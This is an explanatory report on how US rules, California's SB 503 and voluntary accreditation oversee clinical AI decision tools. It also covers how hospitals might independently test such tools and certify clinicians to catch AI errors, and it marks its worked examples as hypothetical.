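A separate federal rule gave hospitals some information about tools that the FDA had not reviewed. The US health department's Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record systems. Since 1 January 2025, it has required certified systems to disclose 31 facts about the predictive tools supplied with them, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of these facts, including a tool's intended use, uses outside that scope, and descriptions of the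 training and test data.

People usually call this set of facts a model card. The California Attorney General (2026) compares it to a nutrition label and notes that it can show whether the developer trained a tool on patients unlike those the tool will assess.

The rule had a wide reach because hospitals get most of their models with their record systems. In a 2023 survey cited by the California Legislature, 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those used models from their record system's developer. Under ONC's *Decision Support Interventions*, the duty also covered models built by others if the developer supplied them as part of its certified product.

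The requirement ends on 28 December 2026. ONC received more than 6,400 comments on its proposal to cut this and other requirements, and published the final rule on 28 October 2026. It kept many other requirements it had planned to drop, but not this one. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that the rule also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. Developers will no longer have to submit results from testing their systems' design on users. They will only have to attest that they meet the design requirement.

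ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* presents the changes as a way to cut developers' costs and support innovation. Regulators also argued that few clinicians had opened the model cards, but that is weak evidence that the cards were useless. A doctor seeing a patient has little reason to read about a tool's training data, but a purchasing committee can read the card once and reject the tool for the whole hospital.

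The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the model card requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). Hospitals and clinicians objected that removing it would leave them to vet AI themselves, as Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports. Leigh Burchell, who chairs the EHR Association, the trade body for record system developers, told HealthDay that its members had "a lot of different perspectives", though the group thought companies should be open about the data behind their AI. After the final rule was published, the EHR Association (2026) welcomed several parts of it but did not mention model cards.

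Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts. A large hospital group may succeed, but a rural clinic has little bargaining power. Commenters also warned that developers might charge extra for features the rule no longer requires, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). ONC has said it may address AI oversight again in its next rule.

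Developers supplied the information about their own models, so the cards were not an independent assessment. A card for the first Epic sepsis model could have listed the company's figures of 0.76 to 0.83 and left out the Michigan results, but it would at least have shown a hospital which patients the company's figures came from.

### California's SB 503

California's SB 503 takes effect on 1 January 2027, four days after the federal requirement ends. It applies to AI decision support with a known or reasonably foreseeable risk of "biased impacts", meaning worse access to care, worse care or worse outcomes for people because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or disability.

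Developers must make reasonable efforts to identify such systems and reduce the risk. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 503* (2026), also requires them to give hospitals and practices:

- the system's intended uses and foreseeable risks
- a summary of the training data, including how well it represents different groups where that information exists
- an account of how they evaluated its performance, limits and bias
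- the checks they made on the quality and suitability of the data
- its expected benefits and outputs
- advice on how to use and monitor it

They must provide this at the first sale, or earlier if the customer asks, and again after a material update, but they do not have to publish it. Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices must regularly monitor the systems and take reasonable and proportionate steps to reduce bias. A hospital using the thyroid tool might compare each quarter how many cancers it missed in patients of different ethnic groups. The California Hospital Association said of an earlier draft that federal law already required providers to make similar efforts.

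The law does not cover how well a tool works overall. A sepsis score that misses two-thirds of cases in every group performs badly but has no biased impact. The developer and the hospital are also the first to judge whether a system carries a risk of bias, and whichever finds no risk has nothing to document or monitor. The law does not name insurers as deployers.

According to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 503* (2025), the July 2025 version of the bill would have required developers to hire an independent auditor from 2030 and publish a summary of the results. By September, the California Legislature (2025) had replaced the audits with reports to the state's public health department, which did not have to test any system itself. The final law requires neither audits nor reports, and it sets no penalty of its own. Complying with it is no defence against a discrimination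 claim, so patients can still sue.

### Voluntary accreditation

Private bodies have begun to fill part of the gap. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit whose members include hospital systems and technology companies. The guidance advises hospitals to set up oversight of their AI, check it for risk and bias, monitor its quality and report safety problems. The two organisations planned to follow it with a voluntary certification. URAC, which accredits pharmacies, insurers and other health organisations, launched an AI accreditation the same month, with separate versions for developers and for organisations that use AI.

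| | Joint Commission | CHAI | URAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The hospital under review | Its members | The developer or user under review |
| Who chooses the data | The hospital, when it tests its own tools | The developer, who fills in CHAI's model card | The developer or user |
| Who can stop publication | Detailed findings are normally private | The developer decides whether to publish its card | Detailed findings are normally private |
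| Who acts on a bad result | It can withhold a certificate | Buyers can reject the tool | It can withhold accreditation |

These reviews mostly examine whether an organisation has sound procedures. A hospital could have an AI committee, trained staff and a monitoring plan, and still use a sepsis score that misses most cases. Good procedures make the hospital more likely to notice the problem, but certification does not show that a particular tool works on its patients.

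CHAI has attracted the most criticism. It proposed a network of laboratories to test AI tools, and in 2024 Republican members of Congress objected that large technology companies and hospital systems could end up judging smaller rivals. Companies that help write a standard may also favour requirements that their own products already meet or that only large companies can afford.

CHAI replied that its members also include start-ups and patient groups, that its standards are voluntary, and that laboratories would have to disclose conflicts of interest with developers. Including industry also has a practical benefit, because the engineers who build these tools know many of the ways they fail. That justifies giving industry a role in drafting the standard, but no say over which products pass. The coin experiments on disclosure also suggest that disclosing a laboratory's conflict is less effective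 than removing it.

SB 503 lets developers meet their documentation duty by following widely adopted industry standards on bias testing, if many kinds of stakeholders helped agree on them. A voluntary standard could therefore determine what Californian hospitals learn about a tool.

### A protocol for testing a tool

None of these arrangements guarantees an independent test, but a hospital can commission one. Suppose it asks a university team with no tie to the developer to study the thyroid tool. The hospital pays a fixed fee, and the contract lets the team publish whatever it finds. The numbers below are invented.

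The team first records the software release, the threshold and the settings, and the developer agrees not to change them during the test. Otherwise the results could mix data from two versions of the tool.

Before looking at any results, the team writes down what it will measure: the share of cancers that the tool flags, the number of false alarms, and the accuracy of endocrinologists with and without the tool. It also writes down how it will determine which nodules are cancerous. If only flagged nodules had a biopsy, nobody would discover the cancers that the tool missed, so the team follows the other patients for two years. It could get a faster answer from old scans of patients whose outcomes are already known, as long as the scans come from the machines that the hospital uses now.

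The tool then runs silently on the next 1,000 nodules, so its output cannot influence the doctors' decisions. A separate specialist reviews the flags soon after each decision and recalls any patient who may need a biopsy, because it would be wrong to withhold a warning of cancer for two years. Fifty nodules prove to be cancer. The tool flagged 45 of them and raised 75 false alarms. Its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 96%, and 45 of its 120 flags were right. It was wrong on 80 nodules, or 8%.

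Next, the team tests the clinicians and the tool together, using old scans so that no patient is at risk. Twelve endocrinologists each read 60 scans without the tool and, some weeks later, the same scans with it. On ten of the scans, the team replaces the tool's answer with a seeded error, a deliberately wrong output. The errors include both harmless cysts labelled suspicious and cancers labelled benign, because clinicians may catch one kind more easily than the other. The team tells the endocrinologists beforehand that the tool can be wrong, but not on which scans.

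| | Endocrinologists alone | Endocrinologists with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Scans on which the tool is right | 80% correct | 90% correct |
| Scans with a seeded error | 80% correct | 65% correct |

Clinicians are more accurate with the tool when it is right and less accurate when it is wrong. The test contains more tool errors than the clinic would see, so the team weights the results by the 8% error rate it measured on local patients. Clinicians' expected accuracy with the tool is 0.92 × 90% + 0.08 × 65%, or 88%, compared with 80% without it. The benefit will be smaller if real errors are harder to spot than seeded ones. The team reports only group results because testing individual clinicians is a separate task.

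The team also reports results by patient group, since the overall detection rate of 90% could hide a difference between men and women. The tool flagged 36 of 38 cancers in women and 9 of 12 in men. The rate for men is 75%, but with only 12 cancers, the confidence interval runs from 47% to 91%. The hospital can't tell whether the tool is worse for men or the difference is due to chance, so it should pool its results with those of other hospitals before drawing a conclusion.

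The hospital should repeat the test after every update that could change the tool's answers. It can reuse the stored scans, which may take only a day, provided the developer has never had them and so could not have trained the software on them. The hospital should also repeat the test on recent patients once a year, because its patients and ultrasound machines change even when the software does not. The AMA seeks a similar schedule for insurers' AI review tools, with audits every year and after significant changes to the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines.

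Before the first test begins, the hospital must decide what result would make it withdraw the tool, or it will be tempted to explain away a poor one. For example, it might decide to switch the tool off if it flags fewer than 40 of 50 cancers, or if endocrinologists do worse with it than without it. A tool that finds 90% of cancers on average would fail the first rule by chance only about 1% of the time. One that finds only 70% would still pass about 8% of the time, which is another reason to repeat the test. The hospital also names someone who can switch the tool off on the day it fails without asking the finance office.

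A small clinic might need many years to see 50 thyroid cancers, so it could not run this test alone. It could rely on a test by a group of hospitals with similar patients and equipment, then check a few dozen of its own scans for obvious failures. Public money would help, because a clinic that cannot afford to test a tool will otherwise have little except the developer's figures to judge it by.

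## Certifying clinicians to use AI without bias

The university team that tested the thyroid tool reported only group results, so the hospital still doesn't know whether a particular endocrinologist can catch the tool's mistakes. It might check her credentials, but people call at least four of them "certification", and they show different things.

### Licences, board certificates, privileges and course certificates

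A state licence lets a doctor practise medicine. Specialty board certification comes from a private board, which judges whether the doctor is ready to practise in a field such as radiology. The American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS, 2026) describes certification as an independent assessment that patients can rely on when choosing a doctor. Privileges are a hospital's permission to do particular work there, such as thyroid biopsies. A certificate of training shows that someone completed a course and perhaps passed a quiz.

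| Credential | Who grants it | AI requirement in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | State licensing board | No board lists AI among the topics it requires for renewal |
| Specialty certification | Specialty board | The radiology board asks nothing about the clinical use of AI tools |
| Privileges | Hospital | Joint Commission guidance calls for training but no test, and hospitals can add their own |
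| Certificate of training | Course provider | Depends on the course |

In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the licensing boards, set out how boards could promote the safe use of AI in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, and it recommended requiring continuing education on AI. Two years later, FSMB's *Continuing Medical Education Board-by-Board Overview* (2026) lists no board that requires it. Of the 67 boards, 55 require education on particular topics, including opioid prescribing, human trafficking and, in Puerto Rico, dengue. The closest requirement to AI is in Massachusetts, for three credits in electronic health records. Requirements can change quickly, since Texas, Louisiana and West Virginia have all recently passed laws adding nutrition. In May 2026 FSMB set up a workgroup on AI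 whose task includes practitioners' qualifications, according to its *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026).

The American Board of Radiology does not test the clinical use of AI tools in its exams. According to its *A Few FAQs About the ABR and AI*, the field is changing too quickly, and too unevenly across thousands of hospitals, for the board to reasonably determine a standard level of skill. The board accepts that it will have to test the subject once AI becomes an expected part of good practice. *AI Presents Opportunities and Challenges for Medical Specialty Boards* (Kaufman, Canon and Wagner, 2026) describes a review that the board commissioned, which covered AI in the certification process but not major changes in clinical practice. The internal medicine board's recent messages about AI concern exam integrity, according to ABIM's *Internal Medicine Board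 Meeting Summary Spring 2026* (2026). It is also updating its exam blueprints over the next several years, so it could add the clinical use of AI. Other specialty boards may take a different view.

Unlike the radiology board, a hospital knows which tools its doctors use, so it could require a test before it grants privileges to use the thyroid tool. Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* asks hospitals to provide training for each role and tool, but not to check whether anyone has learned from it. 24x7's *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use AI Healthcare Certification* explains that the voluntary certification that followed in June 2026 is for hospitals and health systems, not individual clinicians. Ken Grubbs of the Joint Commission told Healthcare Dive that the programme avoids being too prescriptive so that small hospitals can adapt it. That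 is a good reason to be flexible about committees, but the same flexibility may let a hospital meet the training requirement with a slide presentation.

None of the licensing boards' education requirements, the radiology board's exams or the Joint Commission's guidance includes a test of whether clinicians can tell an AI tool's right answers from its wrong ones. The AMA wants the clinical professions to decide what skills clinicians need to use AI, but its framework doesn't propose a test. Medical schools and hospitals may run their own, but patients can't tell from a doctor's licence or radiology certificate whether the doctor has this skill.

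### Independent of sellers and fair to candidates

To certify clinicians without bias, the certifier should be independent of everyone who profits from the AI tools. Its test should also be fair to candidates of different backgrounds, specialties and levels of experience.

A tool's developer knows the product well, so its course may be the best place to learn how to operate it. But the developer benefits when clinicians trust the product, and its course might mostly teach them to follow the tool's recommendations. For example, it might spend an hour on using recommendations and five minutes on rejecting them, then certify everyone who stays to the end.

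An examiner with no commercial interest can do similar damage by grading candidates on how often they agree with the AI. Suppose a test has 80 cases and the AI is right on 60. A candidate who copies every answer scores 100%, while one who accepts the 60 right answers and rejects the 20 wrong ones scores 75%, losing marks for 20 correct overrides.

A test can also be unfair by accident. If every case uses one company's screen layout, candidates from hospitals that bought another product will lose time looking for the flag. Red and green labels disadvantage colour-blind candidates. A family doctor who will use the tool only to decide on referrals should not have to match an endocrinologist at classifying calcium deposits.

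A fair test might well fail more trainees than specialists, because clinical experience affects how people handle AI advice, so unequal pass rates do not prove unfairness. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not, and trainees relied on it differently from fully trained clinicians. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in breast imaging, reports that radiology training strongly protected against automation bias, with an odds ratio of 0.09. Only 20 residents took part, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

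### Who may teach accredited courses

Most US doctors need continuing medical education to renew their licences, and 63 of the 67 licensing boards require at least 15 hours a year. The Accreditation Council for Continuing Medical Education (ACCME) decides which organisations may provide accredited courses. ACCME's *Eligibility* excludes companies whose primary business is making, marketing, selling or distributing healthcare products used by or on patients. With narrow exceptions, these companies' owners and employees may not plan or teach accredited courses. Accredited providers may not run courses jointly with the companies. A subsidiary of an excluded company is also excluded, even if it operates separately.

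| Type of company | Can it be accredited? |
|---|---|
| Drug company or device manufacturer | No |
| Biomedical start-up before it applies for regulatory approval | Yes |
| The same start-up after it applies | No |
| Electronic health records company | Yes |
| Software developer | Yes |
| Insurer | Yes |

These rules treat AI companies inconsistently. A start-up that makes an AI tool for thyroid scans can offer accredited courses until it applies to the FDA, and then has to stop. A company whose chatbot falls outside the device rules can keep offering them. The rules are thus stricter for companies whose products face outside review. A records company that also sells a sepsis alert is hard to classify, because records companies are on the permitted list and device manufacturers are on the excluded one.

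*Commercial Interests in Continuing Medical Education* objects to the treatment of records companies. It compares their courses, which cover only the company's own system, to courses supported by drug companies. Studies have found that the drug-company courses influence prescribing. Records companies can reasonably reply that hospitals need someone to teach staff how to use the system they bought, but this reply is weaker if the system also recommends treatments.

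In July 2026 the advertising-funded answer tool OpenEvidence began offering free continuing education, which some specialty boards also count towards maintaining certification. Clinicians earn credit by reflecting on what they learned from their searches in the tool and how it might affect patient care. AKH, an accredited education company, planned the programme jointly with OpenEvidence. The rules allow this only if OpenEvidence is not an excluded company. Excluded companies include advertising firms that work for drug companies, but it is unclear whether that covers an answer tool that sells advertising space to drug companies.

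Learning from questions about real patients is sensible, but clinicians have to use OpenEvidence to earn these credits, and the announced requirements do not include finding a mistake in its answers.

OpenEvidence (2024) states that its advertisements and answers run on unconnected systems. ACCME's *Guidance on the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) requires such a separation in accredited education and bars advertisers from influencing an AI recommendation engine used in a course. It also requires experienced clinicians to oversee any AI that answers learners' questions live. These safeguards mainly target drug and device companies and do much less about a software developer's own interest in having doctors rely on its product. A body that certifies clinicians would therefore need a stricter rule, such as barring the maker of any tool in the test from teaching the preparatory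 course or setting the questions.

### Required training and whether it works

The Right to Override Act, the bill before the U.S. Senate, would require employers to train clinicians in five subjects:

- how to use the software
- when an override is appropriate
- how to carry one out
- how developers build such software and what data they use
- its limitations, including possible bias

The bill requires no test, so an employer could comply just by giving the lessons. AMIA points out that clinicians train in medicine, not computing, so a lecture on how developers build models may not help them much. A specific warning would help more. For instance, an endocrinologist who knows that a tool was trained on few scans of men can take extra care with male patients.

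Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will require people who oversee AI to have competence and training. Article 4, as adopted in 2024, required organisations to take steps to give staff who work with AI a sufficient level of AI literacy. Neither article prescribes an exam, so hospitals are left to judge competence for themselves.

There is little evidence that training reduces automation bias. In the trial in Pakistan, flawed advice lowered physicians' scores even though they had taken a 20-hour course on AI. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the problem or made no difference. The autism and breast imaging studies compared levels of clinical training, not courses on AI.

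The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends that clinicians practise with deliberately wrong AI advice, assess the patient independently before consulting the AI, and pause when its output conflicts with the patient's condition. The analysis by Berger and colleagues gives some support for also telling clinicians the right answer after each case, though this evidence does not come from randomised comparisons.

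A trial could randomly assign clinicians to a developer's course, a course with seeded errors and immediate feedback, or no course, and test them all on new cases three months later. The researchers should count how often clinicians reject the AI's correct answers as well as how often they accept its incorrect ones, since a course full of seeded errors might teach people to distrust AI. Asking clinicians how confident they feel would not be enough. In the autism study, they tended to be more confident with the tool, but their confidence did not match its accuracy.

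### An assessment for the thyroid tool

Suppose a group of hospitals wants to certify endocrinologists to use the thyroid tool. It would first define the test task as deciding whether a nodule needs a biopsy, with and without the tool. Passing would certify them to use only this AI tool.

A panel of specialists collects 120 old scans with known outcomes from several hospitals and several makes of ultrasound machine. The candidate judges 40 of them without the AI tool. For each of the other 80, she records an answer, sees the tool's output, and then keeps or changes her answer. The output is right on 60 of these 80 scans. On the other 20, the panel has deliberately made it wrong, with 10 false alarms and 10 missed cancers.

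The candidate knows the tool can be wrong but not how often. A quarter of the outputs are wrong, far more than in her clinic, so she will probably be more alert than usual. The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues had a similar proportion of wrong suggestions, and Sánchez cautions against applying its figures directly to practice. Passing shows she can catch errors when she expects them, but not that she will do so at the end of a long shift.

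| Scans | Number | Right before seeing the output | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 40 | | 34 |
| Tool right | 60 | 48 | 57 |
| Seeded error | 20 | 18 | 16 |

She scored 57 out of 60 for adopting correct advice and 16 out of 20 for rejecting incorrect advice. On two of the four scans where she missed a seeded error, she was already wrong before she saw the output, so she may need more practice at reading ultrasound. On the other two she gave up a right answer, which suggests automation bias. In the aided part, 82.5% of her first answers were right, close to the 85% she got right without the tool. If her first answers had been much worse, she might have been guessing carelessly while she waited for the tool.

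Her feedback includes her RAIR (9 of 12) and RSR (16 of 18), but the pass mark does not depend on them. An excellent candidate might give only three wrong first answers that the tool could correct, too few for a meaningful RAIR.

Candidates must pass on each of the two scores. If examiners added all the right answers together, a candidate who accepted every AI output would score 60 out of 80, or 75%, without looking at a scan.

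The panel sets the pass marks before anyone takes the test. In one common method, each member estimates the chance that a barely competent endocrinologist would answer each case correctly, and the panel averages the estimates. Suppose this gives pass marks of 54 out of 60 for adopting correct advice and 14 out of 20 for rejecting errors.

Software can mark the biopsy decisions. Candidates also write a short reason for each override, and two examiners mark the reasons without knowing the candidate's name, employer, specialty or years of experience. Everyone who chooses cases, sets pass marks or marks answers declares their interests, and anyone who receives money from the tool's developer or a competitor steps aside. The certifying body also has a conflict of interest if it earns another fee each time a candidate fails, so it could charge one price that includes a retake.

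Once a few hundred candidates have taken the assessment, a statistician takes those with similar overall scores and compares their results on each case by specialty, experience, sex, ethnicity, first language and the software they use at work. Suppose 80% of those who use the tool at work reject a particular seeded error, compared with 45% of equally strong candidates who don't. If the reason is a small icon that only regular users recognise, the panel should drop the case and rescore everyone.

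A candidate who fails can review the cases she got wrong and appeal within 30 days. Examiners who don't know who she is or what her original mark was then look at the cases again. She may be right, because a recorded outcome can be wrong, for example if a biopsy needle missed the cancer. If the appeal succeeds, the panel corrects the marks of everyone who saw that case. It also retires the cases she reviewed, since she could describe them to others.

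Certification could be used against clinicians. If a certified endocrinologist misses an AI error during a rushed appointment, the hospital might argue that she had proved she could catch it. But she took the test in a quiet room with no patient waiting, so the certificate should record the test conditions, including the time allowed for each scan.

### How precise a score is

A candidate who rejects 16 of 20 seeded errors scores 80%, but luck affects which errors she happens to get. The Wilson interval, a confidence interval for proportions, shows how much this luck matters. If p is the share of errors she rejected, n is the number of errors and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, then:

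interval = [p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.80 and n = 20, the interval runs from about 58% to 92%, so in the long run she might miss more than four in ten such errors or fewer than one in ten. Adding cases would narrow the interval slowly. The times below assume that a quarter of the aided cases still contain errors and that each case takes two and a half minutes.

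| Seeded errors rejected | 95% interval | Aided cases needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 58% to 92% | 80 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 64 of 80 | 70% to 87% | 320 | 13 hours 20 minutes |
| 256 of 320 | 75% to 84% | 1,280 | 53 hours 20 minutes |

A hospital therefore cannot use the short test to make fine distinctions between its doctors. If two doctors would each reject 70% of errors in the long run, their scores will still differ by four or more out of 20 more than a fifth of the time. A hospital that gave a bonus to a doctor who scored 16 but not to one who scored 12 could easily be rewarding luck.

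The short test separates very weak candidates from strong ones more reliably, but it still misclassifies some near the pass mark. If the pass mark is 14 out of 20 errors, a doctor whose true rate of catching errors is 80% will fail about 9% of the time, and one whose true rate is 60% will pass about 25% of the time. With 80 errors and a pass mark of 56, the first doctor will fail about 1% of the time and the second will pass about 4% of the time.

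Few hospitals could release a doctor for a test of more than 13 hours. They could instead spread the 320 aided cases over a year. The doctor would do about six a week, which would take 15 minutes. Some of those cases would fall on busy days, when she is more likely to accept a wrong answer.
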